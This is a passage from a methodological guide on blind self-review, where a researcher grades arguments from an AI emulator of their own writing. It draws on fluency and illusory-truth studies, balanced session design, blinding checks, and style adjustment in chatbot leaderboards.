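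Mrkva and Van Boven compared mixed and separate exposure directly. They showed 400 people Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. Some participants saw a mixture, with some items appearing once and others up to nine times. In other groups, every item in the slideshow appeared equally often. These are the average liking ratings, on a scale centred on zero:

| | Items seen once | Items seen nine times | Difference |
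|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed in one slideshow | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Separate groups | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Mixing more than doubled the effect, almost entirely by lowering the ratings of items people had seen once. If prose works this way, showing the general-purpose model's answers alongside the emulator's would lower the ratings of the former more than it would raise those of the latter. The separate groups still experienced some contrast, though, because they rated their items alongside others they had never seen, which may have made an item seen once feel familiar.

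The evidence is mixed. Wänke and Hansen rely partly on the print-contrast experiment that Aktepe and Heck could not replicate. The pooled data on judged truth are also inconclusive. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations when different people judged the repeated and the new statements, compared with 0.38 when the same people judged both. But the first figure comes from only five effect sizes, and its confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61.

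Giving each source its own session would remove the contrast but create a worse problem, because the organiser could not distinguish a difference between the models from a change in how the original grades. The original might be tired in one session, or might grade more strictly after a week of refereeing.

The organiser needs to keep different styles in separate sessions but doesn't need to separate the sources. If every text in a session has the same neutral wording, the emulator's arguments can be mixed with everyone else's and there will be little contrast in style. Sessions that mix styles should bring out any preference for familiar wording, so they are the right place to test whether the emulated researcher has one.

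The order within a session matters too, because a fluent answer may gain from following a stilted one. With four types of text, A to D, four short sittings can balance this:

| Sitting | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, C, B |

Each type appears once in every position and immediately follows every other type exactly once. A longer review can repeat the pattern with new texts.

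### Instructions that reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is a warning. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, tested how much the timing of a warning matters. In one of three experiments, 282 people read 36 trivia claims, waited twenty minutes and then judged those claims and 36 new ones. Some participants were told before the first reading that half the claims were false. Others were told only before the judging, and the rest got no warning.

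| Warning | Repeated claims judged true | New claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 48% |
| Only before judging | 80% | 46% |
| Before reading and again before judging | 65% | 53% |

Across all three experiments, the effect of repetition was 1.42 standard deviations without a warning, 1.55 with a late warning and 0.68 with an early one. The early warning still worked after three to six days. Saying that "some" claims were false worked as well as saying that "half" were.

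However, early warnings lowered belief in repeated claims generally, including the true ones, and did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones. A warned original might likewise rate everything familiar somewhat lower without getting better at spotting the emulator's mistakes.

Ye and colleagues did not find a reliable benefit from warnings in their pooled data. The average effect was 0.34 with an early warning and 0.44 without one. They suggest that a warning may add little in studies where people already judge truth as they read. They also compared different studies, whereas Jalbert's team randomly assigned people to conditions, so Jalbert's experiments are better evidence that early warnings can work.

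This timing is a problem for blind self-review because originals first encountered their own pet claims years ago, when they wrote them or heard them from a colleague. Any warning the organiser gives now comes long after that, and late warnings had no effect in these experiments.

A fuller explanation may work somewhat better. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) told people about the effect of repetition and asked them to prevent it. This did not reliably help in the first experiment. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that people had understood, and the effect became smaller but did not disappear. In *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets*, Nadarevic and Ziegler report that another warning study had the same limited success.

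In their first experiment, Nadarevic and Aßfalg asked people to consider whether they had seen each statement before. That part of the procedure doesn't suit a blind review, because an original who did this would be looking for their own work, which the blinding is supposed to prevent.

Judging accuracy during the first reading has stronger support. In Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, 527 people only read claims about products and later judged the repeated ones truer than new ones. Another 519 judged whether each claim was true as they first read it, and repetition made no reliable difference to their later judgments. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found that an initial accuracy judgment also reduced the effect of repetition for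 news headlines.

It is less clear whether this works when people have nothing to check a claim against. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh had students first rate falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" for either interest or truth, and later tested which facts each student knew. In one experiment, students who had started by judging truth rated repeated falsehoods no higher than new ones when they knew the right answer (2.32 against 2.44 out of 6). When they didn't know it, repetition still raised their ratings, from 3.87 to 4.02. But the effect disappeared in Bell's study even though participants can't have known anything about the products, because the brands were invented.

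The protection still held after two days in the last experiment by Brashier and colleagues, but Bell and colleagues cite a study in which the effect came back after a week.

The organiser should have the original judge each step on the first reading. Many reviewers skim the whole pile before grading, which exposes them to the texts an extra time without their checking anything. The organiser should therefore hand over one text at a time.

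The last remedy is to point out where the ease comes from. In the classic experiment, from *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991), people recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Recalling twelve was harder, and those who did so rated themselves as less assertive, although they had produced twice as much evidence. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe how this reversed when the experimenters gave people a reason to blame the difficulty on distracting music. People then based their ratings on the number of examples, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve.

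This is encouraging because people went back to using the content once they stopped trusting the feeling. But music is clearly separate from a person's memories, whereas style is part of the text, so an original can't easily tell how much of the ease comes from familiar phrasing and how much from a clear argument. The closest evidence is probably the study of rhyming sayings, in which cautioning people to separate the wording from the claim weakened their preference for rhyme.

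The explanation may also have to match the judgement. A note about ease of reading might reduce bias in judgements of soundness but not in preferences, since Winkielman and Fazendeiro's participants stopped favouring the easy pictures only when the explanation was about their feelings.

People can correct too much, as Oppenheimer's readers apparently did when they blamed the faint toner. Nadarevic and Aßfalg looked for this with repeated statements and found no sign of it. The risk may depend on how obvious the suspected cause is, and "this sounds like me" could be very obvious to an original who has been told to watch for it. So the instruction shouldn't mention the original's own style. It might say:

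> Some of these answers will be easier or more pleasant to read than others because of how they are written. Please don't count this for or against an argument. Decide whether each step follows before you form a view of the whole argument.

Any caution should apply to every text. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked headlines seem more accurate. A researcher who saw a caution on only three answers might trust the rest too much.

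### Texts with a known verdict

None of these remedies is certain to work on a particular original, so the organiser needs some texts whose quality is known in advance.

The original's own forgotten writing, such as abandoned drafts and old internal memos, can be used to test how they grade their real reasoning when they don't know it is theirs. Someone else should choose the pieces, because asking the original what they have forgotten may remind them of it. Colleagues should grade the pieces first, since the original may have good reasons to reject what they wrote ten years ago. If the original later says they remembered a piece, the organiser should report the results with and without it. Simply dropping it could skew the sample, as happened in the experiments with swapped arguments.

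Sound arguments by strangers test for the opposite mistake, marking down good arguments because the prose is unfamiliar. An original who rejects several arguments that other experts consider good may be making this mistake, or may just be a harsh grader. To tell which, the organiser needs to include some equally good arguments written in the original's style.

A seeded flaw is an error that the organiser adds to an otherwise good answer. For example, an answer might argue that training made a model more honest because it lied in 12% of tests before training and 4% afterwards. In the sound version, the test questions were new to the model. In the flawed version, they came from the training set, but the conclusion is the same. The answer includes this detail, so a careful reader can object. If the original researcher approves the flawed answer when it is written in their own style, they have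 missed the error, but the familiar style may not be the reason. They therefore also need to review answers with similar flaws in unfamiliar wording.

An original can't fairly judge the same argument in two styles, because they would remember the flaw. The organiser can toss a coin to decide which style each argument gets. Each text will then be one of four types: sound or flawed, in a familiar or unfamiliar style. The balanced order above works for these too.

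Flaws must be equally common in both styles. Otherwise the original may learn that familiar prose tends to be wrong, as Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust statements that were easy to read. There also shouldn't be too many blatant flaws. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* reports that people found unfamiliar statements less credible among blatantly false ones than among blatantly true ones, whether or not they had seen the statements before. A few absurd answers could similarly lower the grades of the answers around them, so it is better to keep the seeded flaws out of the sessions that compare the models.

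### Checking whether the blinding held

After the grading, the organiser asks the original to guess where the texts came from. Medical researchers do something similar in drug trials, when they ask patients whether they think they received the drug or the placebo. Bang's index summarises the guesses for one source at a time:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all texts from that source

The score runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. Someone who guesses at random between two options should score about 0. "Unsure" answers count in the denominator but not the numerator, so an original who answers "unsure" every time also scores 0.

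Say the original reads 100 answers by the emulator and has to decide, for each one, whether the emulator wrote it. They are right about 60, wrong about 30 and unsure about 10. The index is (60 − 30)/100 = 0.30, which suggests that the blinding partly failed.

That conclusion also depends on how well the original judges answers from other sources. If they are right about 60 of 100 such answers and wrong about 30, they can tell the difference. But if they are right about 30 and wrong about 60, the index for those answers is −0.30. The original is then attributing 60% of all the texts to the emulator, whatever their source, and cannot tell the sources apart.

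The question must have two possible answers besides "unsure". With four sources to choose from, random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and the index would be about −0.50 even with perfect blinding.

Small reviews give very rough results. If the guesses are independent, the 95% margin of error around an index of 0.30 is about 0.18 with 100 texts. With 20 texts and the same proportions it is 0.39, so the researcher could easily have been guessing. An index near zero from eight answers is very weak evidence that the blinding worked.

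A high index doesn't prove that the grades are biased. The original may have attributed an answer to the emulator because the answer was good, just as patients who recover may conclude that they got the drug. The organiser should ask what led the original to each guess, and how strongly they suspected the source while grading. A reason like "it used my example about thermostats", unlike "it was the best one", suggests that the text revealed its source.

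An index of zero also does not rule out an effect of fluency. In the octagon experiment, the 48% recognition rate gives an index of −0.04, which is close to perfect blinding, but participants still tended to prefer the shapes they had seen.

### A session plan

1. At least a week ahead, the original writes down their own answer to each research question and how sure they are of it.
2. The organiser collects the emulator's answers, a general-purpose model's answers, strangers' arguments and the original's forgotten writing, and has them all put into neutral wording. Someone who won't meet the original keeps the list of sources.
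3. The original reads the instruction and answers two questions that check they have understood it. They then grade two practice texts, which don't count but give them something to compare the first real text with.
4. They read four texts per sitting, one at a time and in the balanced order. For each one they mark any step that doesn't follow, name the weakest step and any premise they doubt, and then grade the reasoning. The organiser repeats the instruction at the start of every sitting.
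5. They say whether they would spend a month testing the idea, and hand the text back before seeing the next.
6. In separate sittings, they grade sound and flawed arguments in familiar and unfamiliar wording, using the same questions.
7. Once all the grades are final, they go through the texts from the main sittings again and say whether they would have reached each conclusion for the same reasons. If the organiser wants an overall preference, this is the time to ask for it.
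8. They guess the sources and explain what gave each text away. For the texts in step 6, they also say whether the sentences could be theirs.
9. Only then does the organiser reveal the sources and the seeded flaws.

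## Measuring how much of a preference is due to style

When an original picks the emulator's answers more often than a competitor's, the preference may come partly from the reasoning and partly from the style. The organiser can estimate how much style contributes by rewording some answers and seeing how the original's choices change. This takes hundreds of comparisons. Public chatbot rankings use an easier method that adjusts for style statistically instead of rewording the answers, but it can't distinguish a style that people merely like from one that tends to come with better answers.

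### A model of the choice

A simple model of how the original chooses between two texts, A and B, is:

log-odds of preferring A = constant + weight × difference in reasoning + weight × difference in similarity to the original's style

In symbols:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = c + r × ΔR + s × ΔS

Here p is the probability that the original prefers A. ΔR is how much better A's reasoning is than B's, and ΔS is how much closer A's style is than B's to the original's. The organiser wants to know the weights r and s. The constant c covers anything else that favours A, such as a habit of preferring whichever text comes first.

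The log-odds are 0 when the original researcher is equally likely to pick either text, about 1 when they pick A 73% of the time, and negative when they pick B more often. Effects can be added on this scale without pushing the probability above 100%. Adding 0.5 raises a 50% preference for A to 62%, but a 95% preference only to 97%.

Nobody can measure ΔR directly for an open research question. If they could, the organiser would not need to ask the original researcher. The organiser can instead change the style while keeping the reasoning the same, or add a flaw to one text so that it is known to be worse.

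The model also has no term for agreement with the original's opinions. If the emulator's conclusions match those opinions more often than the competitor's do, the resulting advantage will be included in the constant or mistaken for an effect of reasoning. An organiser who collected the original's own answers beforehand can add a term for agreement.

### How far the preference drops in neutral wording

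In an invented example, an original reads 400 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the emulator and one from a general-purpose model. The organiser randomly chooses 200 of the pairs to be rewritten in neutral wording, so the arguments in the two sets should be about equally good on average. The original prefers the emulator's answer in 70% of the pairs left as written and 55% of the rewritten pairs.

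The preference dropped by 15 points. If the choices are independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.094

The interval therefore runs from about 6 to 24 points. Style probably explains some of the preference, but it could explain only a little or nearly all of it.

In log-odds, the preference fell from 0.85 to 0.20, so style contributed about 0.65. Suppose the rewriting reduced the emulator's lead in style similarity from 0.14 to 0.01, as in the earlier example with LUAR scores. Then s is about 5, and each extra 0.1 of similarity adds about 0.5 to the log-odds.

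The 55% preference that remains in neutral wording does not show that the emulator reasons better, because its interval, 48% to 62%, includes an even split. Even a 65% preference wouldn't show this, because the original might still be favouring conclusions the two share.

The rewriting itself may also cause some of the drop. If the neutral versions lost more of the emulator's arguments than of the competitor's, the preference would fall even if the original didn't care about style. Rewriting the other 200 pairs and then restoring their styles, as in a style swap, reduces this risk.

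With 40 pairs per condition, the margin of error would be about ±21 points, so a measured drop of 15 points would be consistent with no drop. A review of that size would detect a true drop of 15 points only about three times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten would take about 160 pairs per condition, and detecting a drop half as large equally often would take about 620.

At ten minutes per pair, 400 pairs would take 67 hours, and few originals will read that much. The original could instead grade each text once, and the organiser could compare the grades. Twenty texts from each source make 400 possible pairs, but each text appears in 20 of them, and one unusually good answer can win all 20. Treating those pairs as independent would make the margin of error far too small. Pairs on the same research question aren't fully independent either, though the effect is milder. The organiser should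 therefore calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, with all their texts, instead of single pairs.

An organiser who only wants to know whether style sways this original could use paragraph-long arguments, which take a minute or two each. But people may rely on style to a different degree in a paragraph than in a full answer.

### Weighing style against a flaw

The drop in the last example is hard to judge without a comparison, which seeded flaws can provide. In another invented example, each pair contains a sound argument and a different argument with a seeded flaw. When both are in neutral wording, the original picks the sound one 82% of the time. When only the flawed argument is rewritten in the original's style, that falls to 68%.

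| Wording | Picked the sound text | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 82% | 1.52 |
| Flawed text in the original's style | 68% | 0.75 |

The flaw counts for 1.52 and familiar style takes away 0.76 (before rounding), so style has about half as much effect as the flaw. With 200 pairs of each kind, the true ratio could plausibly be between a quarter and three quarters.

The model predicts that the original researcher will choose the text in their own style 68% of the time when two texts are equally sound. It predicts that they will choose a sound text in their own style over a flawed neutral one 91% of the time. The organiser can check both predictions.

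If the original instead chose their own style only 52% of the time when both texts were sound, familiar wording would do little to help good arguments but would still help bad ones. The simple model has no term for this, so the organiser would have to add one for the combination of a flaw and a familiar style. This result should worry the organiser more than a general liking for the style, because it would mainly raise the grades that ought to be low, while a general liking raises all the emulator's grades.

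"Half as much as the flaw" also depends on which flaw is used. The same 0.76 would be small compared with the effect of an arithmetic error that everyone notices, but it could be larger than the effect of a doubtful assumption halfway down the page.

### How chatbot rankings adjust for style

Companies and researchers who rank chatbots have a similar problem. On Arena, the best-known public ranking, people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each chatbot has a strength β:

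log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for answer length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature f, they used the relative difference:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33, while comparing 520 tokens with 500 gives only 0.02. They put these differences on a common scale, then estimated a weight for each feature together with the chatbots' strengths. This is close to the model above, but it includes no measure of reasoning, so any preference the style terms don't explain is attributed to the chatbots' strengths.

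In the new ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, which means that between two equally strong chatbots, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time. The other weights were all about 0.03 or less.

The method is now routine. Arena has used the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar adjustment in a rival ranking. *MedArena* (2026) applies one to clinicians' preferences, and *DSArena* (2026) applies one to people's choices between data analyses.

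However, Arena doesn't adjust every ranking for style. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the ranking of search-based answers went back to unadjusted ratings by default, because style had different effects there.

A change Arena made in May 2026 bears more directly on familiarity. Arena had begun interrupting some ordinary conversations to let people compare answers from two randomly chosen models. It found that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers, and it added a term to remove that advantage. People may have been responding to a style they had just got used to, or the new answer may have fitted better with what came before. Arena doesn't say which in its changelog.

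An organiser can't reuse a style weight from these rankings because the weights vary too much. Huang's team held two rounds of voting on chatbots that AI agents had trained. The weight for bold text was 0.22 in one round and −0.01 in the other, and the weight for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. These estimates are rough, since they are based on only about 800 and 1,100 votes. Also, none of the terms measured whether an answer sounded like the voter.

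### When style and quality vary together

The adjustment works well only if style and quality are not closely related, and often they are. A longer answer may be longer because it explains more, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for this. In *RSI Arena*, one chatbot's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 between the two rounds, and its adjusted rating rose sharply relative to a fixed reference model. The adjustment may have removed too little of the effect of length, but the longer answers may also have been better, since many questions can't be answered well in 61 tokens.

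The largest recent test, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a ranking run by the French government. When bold text was the only feature considered, an answer with one standard deviation more of it than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. Adding the other formatting features reduced this to 19%, and adding length and vocabulary reduced it to 11%. These features tend to occur together, so the estimate for any one of them depends on which others are included.

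The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, switching on Compar:IA's own adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The benchmark results don't show that adjusted rankings are more accurate, even though this change looks like an improvement to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead. Across 38 models, the correlation with a broad index of benchmark scores was 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences are small enough to be chance, so adjusting may not have made the ranking worse either.

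Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the votes can't show whether formatting sways people or comes with better answers. They recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that change the presentation of identical content.

A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Suppose the organiser estimates the style weight without measuring reasoning. The estimate will be roughly:

estimated s ≈ true s + r × d

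Here d is how much better the reasoning gets, on average, with each step closer to the original's style. If d is 0.5, an original who doesn't care about style will still seem to have a style weight half as large as r. Adjusting for style would then remove credit the emulator earned by reasoning well.

This could easily happen, because training on the original's papers may improve both the emulator's imitation and its reasoning. If the closest imitations reason worse, d is negative and the estimate understates the bias. Style and quality don't always improve together. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to do worse on the criteria that mattered most for safety.

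Measuring reasoning, for instance with colleagues' grades, helps only if it doesn't track style too closely. Statisticians check this with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in style that the other measurements predict. If style and reasoning have a correlation of 0.95, the factor is about 10, so 400 pairs estimate the style weight only as precisely as about 40 pairs would if the two were unrelated. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports factors below 2 for all its measurements, which is low enough not to be a concern.

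If every answer from the emulator in a blind self-review sounds like the original and no other answer does, knowing an answer's style is the same as knowing its source. The organiser could then attribute all of the preference to style, or none of it, and fit the grades equally well, no matter how many grades they collected.

Neutral rewrites and style swaps separate style from reasoning because the organiser, not the author, decides which style each argument gets. If the organiser decides by coin toss, style and reasoning will be unrelated on average. An organiser who can't rewrite any texts doesn't have this control, so they should report both the unadjusted and adjusted preferences and shouldn't call the difference bias.

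### When quality is hard to see

The damage a style bias does depends on how clearly the original researcher can see the difference in reasoning, which may be hard to see in research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which first required finding out how much human researchers agree.

Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each one. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement afterwards was no better, at 49%, and reached 68% only for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident.

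For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Although these pairs were picked for being clear, the team estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with the verdicts only 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time, so a model can't yet replace the original researcher as a judge.

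To see why this matters, take an invented style bias of 0.3 in log-odds. Between two equally good texts, that gives a 57% preference for the familiar one. Now let the worse text have the familiar style, and treat the agreement rates from *TASTE* as if they were the chance of picking the better proposal:

| Chance of picking the better text in equal styles | Chance when the worse text has the familiar style |
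|---|---|
| 97% (an obvious error) | 96% |
| 77% | 71% |
| 53% | 46% |

The bias hardly changes the reviewer's choice when one text has an obvious error. In the last row, the reviewer picks the worse text more often than the better one, because the quality difference is worth only 0.12 and the familiar style is worth 0.3.

An original may judge more consistently than these figures suggest, because the figures measure agreement between people rather than accuracy. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. An original could have firm views on all of this and apply them reliably, even if no colleague shares them. To check, the organiser can slip in a few texts that the original graded months earlier. If the grades change a lot,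 even a weak preference for familiar style could decide many of the comparisons.

Other disagreements arose because one of the researchers had misread the proposal (17% of cases) or both found the text confusing (6%). Originals are probably less likely to misread prose like their own, so some of the advantage of familiar style may come from understanding the argument better. That isn't quite the same bias as finding an argument more convincing because it reads smoothly. Asking the original to state each answer's main claim before grading it would show how often they misread it.

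All the proposals in *TASTE* came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so differences in style probably had little influence on the researchers' choices. If the prose had varied more, the researchers might have agreed more often just because they liked the same kind of writing.

Pairs that colleagues grade about equally are best for measuring the style bias, because a small bias changes the most choices there. Pairs with a clear gap in grades are better for testing whether the original can recognise good reasoning. It is safer for the organiser to select pairs by colleagues' grades than by the original's confidence, which could come from familiar wording.
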